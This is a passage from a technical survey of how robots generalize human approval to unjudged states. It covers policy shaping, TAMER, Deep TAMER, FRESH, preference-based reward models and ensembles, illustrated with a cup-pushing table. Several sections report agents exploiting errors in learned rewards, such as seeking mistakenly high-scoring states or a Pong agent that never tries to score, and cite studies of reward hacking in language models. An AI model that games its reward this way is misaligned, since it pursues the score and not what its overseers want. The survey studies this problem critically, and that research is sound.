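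Their larger claim is that the rules let a robot choose safe actions in unexplored states. Neither experiment could test this, because the simulated grid had no penalty for a fall and the real arm held the cup in its gripper throughout.

The position of the goal also favoured a global tally. If (6,6) is the north-east corner, pushing east is right on 42 of the 48 squares other than the goal, and so is pushing north. At least one of the two is right on each of those squares, and pushing south or west never is. A robot that ignores its position and favours east or north will therefore rarely go wrong. This left Similarity little to add, which fits its failure to outperform Best Action.

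### The same rules at the edge of a table

Unlike this grid, the cup table that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used for AMPS has a 125-point penalty for a fall, and its goal is at (5,3). Neither they nor Sarraf and Short tested borrowed approvals on that table, but the outcome is easy to calculate.

Suppose people approve of every push that brings the cup closer to the goal. Pushing east brings it closer on 40 of the 48 squares, all except the eight on the east edge. Pushing towards higher-numbered rows brings it closer on 18 squares, towards lower-numbered rows on 24, and west on none. East therefore gets the most approvals if judgements are spread evenly over the table. It also gets the most if people mostly watch shortest routes from the start square, because three of the five pushes on such a route go east.

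Now the cup slides onto (5,2), a new state that nobody has judged, while the robot is alone. Each of the five actions starts with a probability of 0.20, and Best Action raises the push east to 0.30. The probabilities then add up to 1.10, so rescaling lowers the push east to about 0.27. The approvals have raised the risk of a fall from 20% to 27%, although each was correct in the state where the person gave it.

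Subtracting disapprovals from the tally would not solve the problem. Even if people had judged every push on every square, east would have 40 approvals and 8 disapprovals, still the best balance of any action, because the edge squares are too few to offset the rest of the table.

After a fall, the Q-value of the push that caused it drops from 0 to about −12.5, and at the starting temperature of 0.5 the robot will practically never repeat that push from the same square. But the robot's table stores each square separately, and Best Action still favours east on every other edge square the robot has not explored. The robot could break a cup on each of them before learning to avoid the whole edge.

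Whether Similarity avoids this depends on its features. One suitable set has a digit for each side of the cup, which is 1 if the table continues on that side and 0 otherwise. With the digits ordered north, south, east, west, squares (3,2) and (4,2) are both 1111, and the edge square (5,2) is 1101. If all four digits must match, approvals for pushing east cannot carry over from the inner squares to the edge. If three matching digits are enough, the approvals can carry over, and Similarity makes the same mistake as Best Action.

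With exact matching, the robot can borrow approvals for (5,2) only from other squares along the east edge. People will have approved of pushes in opposite directions there, depending on which side of the goal the cup was. Two more digits, for whether the goal's row is higher or lower than the cup's, would separate these cases. But then only (5,1) would have the same string as (5,2), and if nobody has approved of a push there, the robot has nothing to borrow. Each added digit makes a bad match less likely but leaves fewer squares to borrow approvals from.

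| What the robot does at (5,2) | Chance that its next action drops the cup |
|---|---|
| Borrows nothing | 20% |
| Best Action, raising the push east by 50% | 27% |
| Best Action as in the pseudocode, halving the push east | 11% |
| Similarity with all six digits and an approval from (5,1) | 18% |
| Borrows one disapproval of pushing east from (5,1) | 5% |
| Copies the approved push from (4,2) and allows no other, as AMPS does with its own approvals | 100% |

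Similarity barely reduces the risk even with ideal features, because it makes the right push more likely without ruling out the wrong one. Disapprovals would give more protection, but neither rule carries them over, and a teacher who judges pushes only afterwards would have to see a cup fall from (5,1) before the robot had a disapproval to borrow. The modest size of the 50% increase matters because a robot that trusted borrowed approvals as fully as AMPS trusts local ones would certainly drop the cup, as the last row shows.

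Sarraf and Short propose replacing the binary digits with positions, which they expect to make more complicated tasks easier. Positions alone would be a poor choice for this hazard, because (4,2) and (5,1) are the same distance from (5,2).

### Grouping states automatically

A programmer who writes features by hand has to know in advance which differences between states matter. Several researchers have instead tried to have a program find similar states. Their agents store advice (an action named by a person or program) rather than approvals, but the question of where to reuse it is the same.

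Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, group states using k-means, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. Advice for one state then applies to its whole group. When the adviser gives no advice, the agent reuses the stored action with a probability that falls over time, so it gradually relies more on its own experience. In one of their tests, a simulated home robot crosses a room using an image taken from above. If it collides with something, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. For the same number of interactions with the adviser, the agents learned better with stored advice than without it. The adviser was always a program.

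The weakness of this method is that it makes so few groups. In the home robot task, the standard procedure for choosing the number of groups gave four. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, object that so few groups can put states that call for different behaviour in the same group. With four groups for a whole room, advice to drive straight ahead across open floor could easily apply to a picture in which the robot faces a wall.

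The replacement method compares embeddings. The encoder is trained on the behaviour of an agent that has already learned the task, so that the embedding of the last 16 states predicts what this agent does next. Two situations therefore count as the same if a competent agent would act alike in both, even if they look different. The learner searches its memory for embeddings whose cosine similarity to the current one exceeds a threshold between 0.95 and 0.995. It takes the five closest and combines their actions by voting or averaging. If their actions differ too much, it ignores them.

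The agreement check matters most when actions are continuous, because averaging sound advice can produce a bad action. For example, swerving left and swerving right would each avoid an obstacle, but the average of the two would steer the robot into it.

Exact matching rarely finds a match in such tasks. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent that reused advice only in identical states did so 18 times on average. Grouping states raised this to 6,032 times, and using one of the two encoders raised it to 28,025. In a simulation of a four-legged walking robot, exact matching found no matches.

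When Liang and Cruz lowered the similarity threshold so that the walking robot reused more advice, it learned faster at first, but later it kept mixing in unsuitable advice and never settled on a good policy. The encoder also cannot distinguish good advice from bad, and performance suffered when the adviser's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%.

On the cup table, an encoder of this kind should separate (4,2) from (5,2), because a competent agent pushes east from only one of them. But the method needs a competent agent before learning starts, and a robot in a new home does not have one for its owners' particular wishes. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of their improvement may come from this additional training rather than from better matching.

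A person can also state where advice applies. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lets the user give rules such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". If the user objects to an action the agent is about to take because of earlier advice, the program shows the situation that prompted that advice next to the current one. The user then names a difference between them, which becomes the condition for an exception. A user shown (4,2) beside (5,2) could answer that the table ends on the east side, and this answer would cover the whole edge. Bignold and colleagues found that rules helped the agent about as much as advice given state by state, with far fewer interactions. However, the exception is added only if somebody is there to object before the push.

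### Transfer through explanations in words

People often explain an action by giving a reason for it, and the same reason can apply in many situations. A Frogger player might explain a move by mentioning the car approaching from the side, a reason that applies on any map with cars. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, use such explanations to extend policy shaping to maps where nobody has given feedback.

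The researchers start with examples that each contain a state, an action and a sentence describing the action. The state is only the 3-by-3 block of squares around the frog, so that the sentences cannot become tied to distant, irrelevant parts of the map. They then train an encoder-decoder network, a design used for machine translation, to turn each sentence back into its state and action.

On a new map, the agent uses the network to check every stored sentence against every possible action, and selects the sentence that best describes taking one of those actions in its current surroundings. The network's probabilities for each action, given that sentence, then replace the approval counts in the product formula. The agent treats two situations as the same when the same stored sentence fits both best. It relies on the sentences most at the beginning and increasingly on its own Q-values as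 it learns.

The experiment used programs instead of human teachers. A thousand trained programs, each crossing one row of a training map, supplied the moves, and a grammar built from human descriptions produced the sentences. To imitate careless teachers, the researchers made the grammar follow the correct rule only 80% or 60% of the time. Each of the two sets had between 1,400 and 1,500 examples. A shorter 2018 version of the paper gives 80% and 60% as the chance of incorrect feedback, which contradicts the full text.

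Harrison and colleagues tested the agents on three new maps, with obstacles on 25%, 50% or 75% of spaces. They compared these agents with a plain Q-learning agent and with a policy-shaping agent that had the same examples without the sentences. The agents with sentences learned fastest on all three maps. When a fifth of the moves went wrong at random, only they settled on a good policy for the 50% map within 25,000 games. When moves always worked, the agent with the less accurate teacher did better on two maps. The researchers suspect that the teacher's errors kept the network from fitting its examples too closely.

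The comparison does not quite establish the researchers' conclusion that language provides knowledge that past observations alone do not. The agents with sentences also had a trained network, which can generalize by itself, and the researchers did not test a network trained to predict actions from the same 3-by-3 blocks without sentences. They measured total reward during learning, where a death subtracted only 10 points and reaching the goal added 100. The results therefore indicate how quickly the agents learned, but not how often they died.

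The 3-by-3 block would be useful on the cup table. When it is centred on (5,2), three squares are missing on the east side, so a sentence about pushing the cup across open table would describe it badly. But the block does not include the goal when it is centred on most squares, so the agent would have to learn the goal's direction some other way.

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, repeated the idea with explanations from real people. They used 1,935 examples about Frogger written by workers on an online platform, and images of the game instead of a grid. One network generates a piece of advice for each new image, much as other networks caption photographs. A second network takes the image and the advice and scores the possible actions. The advice has most weight at the start and none in the last 4,500 of 10,500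 games.

The agent with advice soon learned a workable policy, while an agent without it struggled to reach the goal for about 3,000 games. This shows that unscripted human explanations can be good enough to learn from. How much the words contributed is unclear, because only the advised agent had also learned from the human actions in the examples. The new images came from the same game as the examples, so this was a less demanding test of transfer than Harrison and colleagues' new maps.

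### Partial states

A supervisor can also tell the robot which parts of a state mattered when giving approval. *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2017) proposes this for robots that interact with people. It builds on the group's earlier method, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), in which the robot announces each action and the supervisor can cancel or replace it before it happens. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot acts and records approval as a reward of +1. A cancelled action gets −1.

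The new element is the partial state. When approving or cancelling, the supervisor highlights the relevant features, and the robot stores only those. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. To compare a stored partial state *s'* with the current state *s*, the robot uses only the *n'* features that the supervisor highlighted:

$$\Delta(s,s') = 1 - \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\left(s'_i - s_i\right)^2$$

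For each action, the robot finds the stored case with the highest similarity Δ and multiplies Δ by that case's reward. It proposes the action with the highest product. The robot therefore treats two situations as the same if they agree on the highlighted features, even if they differ in everything else. This lets it generalize from few examples, whereas a neural network would need many.

The cup table shows that highlighting the right feature may not be enough. Suppose the supervisor approved of pushing east from (4,2) and highlighted the cup's column, scaled so that column 4 is 0.8 and column 5 is 1. The similarity at (5,2) is then 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, so the robot predicts a reward of 0.96 for pushing the cup off the table. If the feature were instead 1 when the table continues to the east and 0 when it does not, the similarity would be 0 and the robot would predict no reward for the push.

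SPARC can correct the error without breaking a cup. The robot announces the push, the supervisor cancels it and again highlights the column, and the robot stores −1 for pushing east from column 5. That case now matches every square on the east edge perfectly, while approvals from column 4 still match column 4 best. One cancellation therefore protects all eight squares, even after the supervisor leaves. Best Action and Similarity do not transfer disapproval in this way.

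The 2017 proposal had no experiment, but *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), by the same authors, reports a test of the method in two English primary schools. Children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game in which they fed animals the right food, while a small humanoid robot gave hints and encouragement. The robot could choose from 655 actions. The state had 210 numbers, including the animals' energy and the distances between them, so nearly every moment of play was a state that nobody had judged.

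One teacher, a psychology student who did not know how the learning worked, supervised the robot with 25 children. The robot then played unsupervised with another 25 children, using what it had stored. A third group of 25 had a passive robot that gave only the instructions.

The unsupervised robot chose only types of action that the teacher had used and timed them similarly in relation to the child's last successful feeding, but it used them with different frequencies than the teacher did. Children with either active robot discovered more correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive one, with no difference between the two active robots. These differences did not affect how much the children learned. On a scale where 1 means learning everything they had not known, the average gains were 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the unsupervised one and 0.12 with the passive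 one.

Senft and colleagues point out that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well, since they compared the robot only with its teacher and with a robot that did nothing. The study is still stronger evidence for transfer than the simulations, because a real person's judgements guided a robot through new situations with new children. Mistakes in this setting were mild, such as a badly timed word of praise, so the study did not test whether the method prevents serious ones.

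The robot probably also stored some good actions as bad ones, because it treats a refusal as a disapproval. The researchers had expected the teacher to accept more suggestions as the robot improved, but the numbers she accepted and rejected stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. She wrote in her diary that the robot often suggested good things but that she was "auto-skipping them", partly because the suggestions came too fast.

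More recent systems use language to select the relevant features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and marks which parts of the state matter, such as the robot's distance from a laptop or the angle of a mug. Training penalizes the robot's scoring function when the other parts affect its output. Because the language model can mark the wrong parts, the researchers also tested the method with marks known to be correct.

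Selecting features helps only if the robot's state includes the one that matters. Senft and colleagues list this among the main limits of partial states, since a supervisor may judge by something the robot does not represent. If the cup robot's state holds only a row and a column, nobody can highlight the end of the table. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that it is often unrealistic to specify all the relevant features before a robot enters a home. Its method uses people's spoken or written corrections to revise the set of features afterwards, and demonstrations to learn how much weight to give each one.

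## Training a model to predict approval

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a program tunes until the outputs match the judgements people have given. The robot can then give the model any state and action and get a predicted judgement. With the methods described so far, the robot can tell when no stored judgement fits the current state. With a trained model, it gets a number for a push east from (5,2), where nobody has judged anything, just as it does for a push that people have approved of forty times, and it can't tell the two cases apart from the number alone.

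### TAMER

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program records each press as a number *h* and fits a function Ĥ(*s*,*a*) that predicts the number this person would give for action *a* in state *s*. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It receives no environmental reward, so the person alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

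In the first version, Ĥ is linear. The programmer describes each state and action with features *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the prediction is the sum of these features, each multiplied by its weight. After a judgement, the program corrects every weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\Big[h - \sum_j w_j f_j\Big]\,f_i$$

This update resembles the Q-learning update but has no term for the next state. When the person presses nothing, the program changes nothing, because the person may have stopped paying attention. A TAMER agent therefore doesn't need to detect whether somebody is watching. Without feedback, it keeps choosing the actions it predicts the person would approve of.

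Judgements arrive late, since people need time to react. If actions follow each other quickly, a press could refer to any of several. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, divide the credit using a probability distribution *f* over reaction times. An action that began *t*<sub>1</sub> seconds before the press and ended *t*<sub>0</sub> seconds before it gets the share

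$$c = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

In one of their tasks, an action lasts about 0.15 seconds, and they assume that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program weights the features of these actions by their credit, adds them up, and makes a single correction. Splitting credit this way would be unnecessary for the cup robot, because each push takes several seconds.

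### Why TAMER does not look ahead

Q-learning adds up future rewards because the reward for a single push, −1, doesn't show where the push leads. Knox and Stone argue that a person's judgement already takes into account where the push leads. Someone who approves of the first push east does so because it brings the cup closer to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

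Adding up approvals can also make a bad policy look good. Suppose a person gives +1 for every push towards the goal and doesn't judge pushes away from it. With the cup task's discount factor of 0.9, five approved pushes along a shortest route add up to 4.10, while pushing the cup forwards and back forever, with every second push approved, adds up to 5.26. A robot that maximized this sum would never finish. A TAMER robot compares only the predicted approval for each possible next push, which is higher for the push towards the goal.

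However, the agent depends entirely on the person's foresight. The person may approve of an action whose harm appears only later, and the agent has no environmental reward to correct the mistake. Knox and Stone leave tasks with hidden or delayed results to future work.

The agent also has no separate rule for exploring. While a person watches, disapproval lowers the approval predicted for an action until another action's prediction is higher, so the trainer can steer the agent through the alternatives. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, though they note that it fails for actions the trainer doesn't know about. Once the trainer leaves, exploration stops. AMPS also repeats approved actions when nobody is watching, but only in states where some actions have been approved, while a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval in every state.

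### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling blocks and clears each row that fills up. The 10-by-20 board allows more than 2<sup>200</sup> arrangements, so almost every board is an unseen state. They described each board with 22 features from earlier Tetris programs, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of covered holes. The model scores a placement by how it changes these features, so if a person disapproves of a placement that covers a hole, the disapproval applies to covering holes on any board.

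Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. The fastest-learning rival program cleared 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. Slower-learning methods eventually did far better, with one clearing 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. The agents then used a fixed model to play on boards nobody had judged, and one cleared 809 lines in one game. This is good evidence that approval can transfer to unseen boards if someone has already worked out which features matter.

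In the second task, Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained TAMER agents for three runs of twenty attempts each, with the first run as practice. The study compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for the first five attempts and then performed about equally. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. Knox and Stone conclude that human feedback produces a good policy quickly, but that well-tuned learning from scores reaches higher peak performance.

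### A linear model at the edge of the table

The cup table shows why good features are not enough. Suppose the robot uses two features to predict approval for a push east. One is always 1, and the other is 1 if the table continues east and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at zero. People approve of pushing east from several inner squares, and each approval is recorded as +1.

On all those squares both features equal 1, so each correction changes the two weights by the same amount, and they settle at 0.5 each. At (5,2) the second feature is 0, so the predicted approval for pushing east is 0.5. If nobody has judged any other push, the other predictions are still 0. A TAMER robot would then push the cup off the table every time, while a robot without a record would do so one time in five.

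The robot's state included the feature that mattered, but people had only judged cases in which it had the same value. Suppose people also disapprove of pushing east from one edge square, recorded as −1. The weights that fit both kinds of judgement are −1 and 2, and the prediction becomes −1 on all eight squares of the east edge. This one disapproval improves the predictions more than any number of further approvals from the middle would.

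### Learning from images

When the state is a camera image, nobody can write suitable features by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear formula with a neural network, which learns its own features. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the state was the two most recent screens, or 51,200 brightness values.

The network has two parts. An encoder reduces the screens to 100 numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a predicted judgement for each action. Before anybody gave feedback, the researchers trained the encoder on images from random play, together with a separate network that learned to reconstruct the screens from the 100 numbers. Only the small network learns from the person's feedback, which leaves far fewer weights to adjust.

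For each judgement *h*, training reduces the loss

$$\ell = w(t^s,t^e,t^f)\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The weight *w* is the probability that a press at time *t<sup>f</sup>* refers to the action that lasted from *t<sup>s</sup>* to *t<sup>e</sup>*. Warnell and colleagues assume a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and the press that judges it. At about 20 actions per second, each press is a low-weight label for about 76 actions. Because people press a key only about once every 25 steps, the program also stores all judgements and retrains on random samples of them every ten steps.

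Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after ten minutes of practice. The average agent outscored the trainers' average after seven minutes, and a professional game tester after fifteen. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Several deep reinforcement learning programs without human feedback had scored between 35 and 70 out of 270, even after days of training. Five other people trained the original linear TAMER on the same screens, and it learned nothing useful. Linear TAMER predicts approval from a weighted sum of brightness values, which cannot easily express a condition such as "the ball is level with the pins", so the form of the model matters as well as the feedback.

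However, Bowling is a narrow test of transfer because every screen shows the same lane, so fifteen minutes of feedback can cover much of what the agent will ever see. The encoder could also miss important details in a real room. It is trained to reconstruct the whole picture accurately, and a detail that takes up few pixels, such as the end of a table, has little effect on that accuracy even if a person's approval depends on it.

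### Replacing the counts in policy shaping

A robot that has both approvals and an environmental reward can combine policy shaping with a network. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz do this with Deep Policy Shaping, described in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (2021). Their method keeps the product formula but replaces the counts, which have no effect in unjudged states, with a network that estimates the probability *y* that each action is right.

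The network's training allows for mistaken judgements. With *h* equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a disapproval, and *C* again the teacher's accuracy, the probability of the judgement is

$$L(y \mid h) = y\,C^{h}(1-C)^{1-h} + (1-y)\,C^{1-h}(1-C)^{h}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If *C* is 0.9 and the network is certain that an action is right, a disapproval still has a probability of 0.1, which gives a loss of 2.3. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the loss would be unlimited, and a single accidental label could distort the model.

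In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz point out that Bayes' rule turns this expression back into the formula for counts. But training looks for the *y* that makes the judgements most probable instead of applying Bayes' rule. After a single approval that value is 1, whereas the count formula gives 0.9, so the network can become too confident on little evidence. Wei and colleagues guard against this by forcing its outputs steadily closer to 0.5 as learning proceeds, so that the environmental reward eventually determines the robot's actions.

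The test used a simulated arm with two joints that must touch a target. A program that had already learned the task gave the feedback instead of a person. Averaged over 100 random settings of the learning program, correct feedback improved the total reward by 16% compared with learning from the reward alone. When a quarter of the judgements were wrong, the improvement was 4% and not statistically significant, and when 40% were wrong, there was no improvement. With the best of ten settings, the improvement was 35% with correct feedback and 15% with a quarter of the judgements wrong. The network always received the teacher's true accuracy as *C*, which a programmer would not know for a real person.

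### Disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar state

A neural network can output 0.95 where the counts would give 0.5, even in a state unlike any in its training data. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *FRESH* that neural networks typically produce an output for any input and have no measure of confidence, so an agent needs some way to reject their predictions.

Their solution is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same judgements with random differences between them. Where there are many judgements, the models should all fit them and agree. Where there are none, each model extrapolates in its own way, and their answers should scatter. To save computation, FRESH uses one network with shared early layers and ten separate final parts, called heads, for judging actions. Each head starts from random weights and trains on its own random sample of the feedback. (Ten more heads predict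 whether a state is good, because people in this study judged both.)

Each head *j* picks the action it considers best, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is that action's number in the program's list. The confidence in state *s* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the *K* picks:

$$c(s) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(p_j - \bar{p}\right)^2}$$

If the agent takes the action that the heads favour on average, and the confidence exceeds a threshold, it earns a bonus on top of the game's score. Otherwise it gets no bonus.

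This formula is flawed because the numbers assigned to actions are only labels. The actions in Bowling are to do nothing, move up, move down and release the ball. If the program numbers them 1 to 4 in that order, the confidence is 0.47 when five heads predict "up" and five predict "down", but −0.58 when they split evenly between "nothing" and "release". The threshold that worked best was 0, so the agent would accept the first prediction and reject the second, though the heads are equally divided in both cases. In practice, about 97% of the predictions about actions passed the threshold.

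FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, and matched an expert in a skiing game. With a single head, it scored below the expert in Bowling. Ten heads did better than five or twenty, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that too few give a poor estimate of confidence while too many make training harder. They report that Deep TAMER averaged around 180 with one network, so a high score doesn't require an ensemble.

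Rejecting a prediction does not make an agent safe, because the agent then relies on the environmental reward, which gives no warning in a state the agent has never visited.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Many researchers now train the model on comparisons instead of single judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network *r̂*, the reward model, gives a score to every step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking by pairwise comparison, converts two such sums into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

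$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_k = \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^k,a_t^k)$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

For example, two clips of the cup robot might both begin with a push east from (2,1), which the model scores at 0.6. In the first clip, the robot then pushes the cup east again, which also scores 0.6. In the second, it pushes the cup back west, which scores −0.4. The sums are 1.2 and 0.2, so the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person does, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is nearly three times as large.

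A correction raises the score of every step in the preferred clip and lowers the score of every step in the other. Both clips begin with the same push, so the two changes to its score cancel out, and only the scores of the second pushes change. The model can gradually learn which steps matter if people compare enough clips that share some steps and differ in others.

Comparisons can rank actions that a person would approve of equally. Somebody may press "good" for each push on a direct route and on a slightly longer one, but still pick the direct route when shown both. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either action meets the person's standard, as an approval does, so one clip is ranked above another even if both end with a broken cup. The scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities of preference unchanged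 when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to average zero. An unattended robot can use such a model to find the highest-ranked push, but not to tell whether that push is acceptable.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

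Unlike TAMER, these agents look ahead and maximize the sum of predicted rewards, so they seek out states where the predicted reward is high, including any where it is high by mistake. For this reason, the researchers collected new comparisons throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the agent sometimes learned to play Pong without ever trying to score.

### Robots since 2025

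These methods are now several years old, and robotics researchers have kept the basic design but changed where the data comes from. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and found 20 studies in which real people trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robot. Whatever form the feedback took, the developers had to convert it into a reward score. Human feedback alone was not enough, so they often trained the robot in simulation first, sometimes with artificial feedback, and used people's judgements to refine the result. Ten of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

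In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone using an ensemble of reward models that learned from comparisons of simulated flights. A real 220-gram drone then performed loops and a vertical figure of eight without further training. Their method reached 88.4% of the score of a drone trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard method based on Bradley-Terry. However, the hand-written reward is a doubtful measure of performance because it agreed with people's preferences only 60.7% of the time.

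The drone study also shows that, without intervention, the models in an ensemble can converge on identical predictions, and their disagreement then carries no information. To prevent this, Merk and colleagues restart the worst model before each round of training and penalize the ensemble if its average disagreement departs from a chosen target. Because the programmer partly sets the overall level of disagreement, only the differences between states can indicate which are unfamiliar. Their program gives the drone extra reward for visiting states where the models disagree. This is sensible in a simulator, but an unattended robot with a real cup would need a penalty for visiting those states instead.

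Other researchers try to use less human feedback. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to a reward based on existing knowledge of the task, so the robot has some guidance even where people have given little feedback. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses recordings of real robots already labeled as successes or failures, and treats a successful attempt as preferred to a failed one. This requires examples of both, but many tasks in the recordings had too few attempts or far more failures than successes.

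People tend to give more approvals than disapprovals. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality beside a robot and rate whether it kept enough distance from others. Half could rate whenever they wanted, while the program prompted the rest after every third crate. Prompted participants gave more ratings, 9.2 on average compared with 5.2, but 93% of theirs were positive, compared with 78%. Each person therefore gave roughly 0.6 disapprovals with prompts and 1.2 without. Voluntary ratings also matched how safe people felt much more closely. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. Even so, a model trained on the prompted ratings would have had fewer disapprovals from which to learn where approval ends.

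These gaps matter most when the surroundings change. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a reward model trained with certain objects may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states that contain new ones. Some developers hope to fill the gaps with very large models trained on data from many robots, but those models also score every state, including unfamiliar ones.

### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

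Averaging several models reduces errors that differ from model to model. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) shows this in a small grid world. Among new agents trained on a single learned reward, almost as many did substantially worse than the original agent as did better. New agents trained on the average of five models all did at least as well as the original, because a mistaken high score in one model seldom appeared in the other four.

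Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. Consider an ensemble of the linear models described above, with approvals only from inner squares. Each model starts with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and trains on its own sample of the approvals. Every model ends up predicting an approval between 0.4 and 0.6 for a push east from the edge, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other push. They all pick the push east, which drops the cup, so FRESH's formula gives the maximum confidence of 1. The models differ slightly more at the edge than in the middle of the table, but only because of their starting weights. They all make the same error because nobody has judged a push at the edge.

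Research on language models has found the same limit on a larger scale. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining, but neither kind kept the trained system from exploiting errors in the scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges, as it grows, on the policy that suits the biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement as "blind to an error shared by all judges".

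Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured this in a simulated robot task much like pushing a cup. Their three models predict how a block will move, not what a person will approve of, but the study uses disagreement between them in the same way. They changed the simulation partway through a run and compared the models' next predictions with what happened.

| Change | Error in predicted position | Disagreement |
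|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| Higher friction | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Unexpected shove, when it happens | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

On the slippery floor, the models became much less accurate but agreed with each other more. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the models' inputs, which include the block's position but not how it responded to earlier pushes. A slippery floor shows up only in that response. They think a more varied ensemble would not help, because none of its models would represent the change.

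One simple signal, the gap between the predicted and actual images measured in the model's own features, did double on the slippery floor. A robot can compute this gap without a person present, but only after the push. It could then slow down or call for help before the next push.

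## Reward models meant for any robot and any task

Each model described so far learns one task from judgements of that task, so a household robot would need a new model and a new round of judgements for every chore. Researchers are now building reward models that can be trained once and used for many robots and tasks. Such a model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and scores how well the robot has carried out the instruction. A robot could therefore receive scores in a home where nobody has judged anything, based on data recorded with other robots in other rooms.

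These reward models start from a vision-language model, a network that is trained on very large collections of images and text and can answer questions about pictures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. Some of the earliest based the reward on how well an image matched a description of the task. Others asked a vision-language model which of two images better fitted the task and trained a smaller reward model on the answers. The most recent methods continue training the vision-language model itself on scored robot videos.

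### Success, progress and approval

Most of the labels in this training involve no human judgement. Robot datasets consist mainly of demonstrations. Developers count each one as a success and often label progress by elapsed time, so frame *t* of a *T*-frame video gets the label *t*/*T*. A five-push demonstration on the cup table would produce the labels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the demonstrator made one push away from the goal and another back, the push away would still get a higher label than the push before it.

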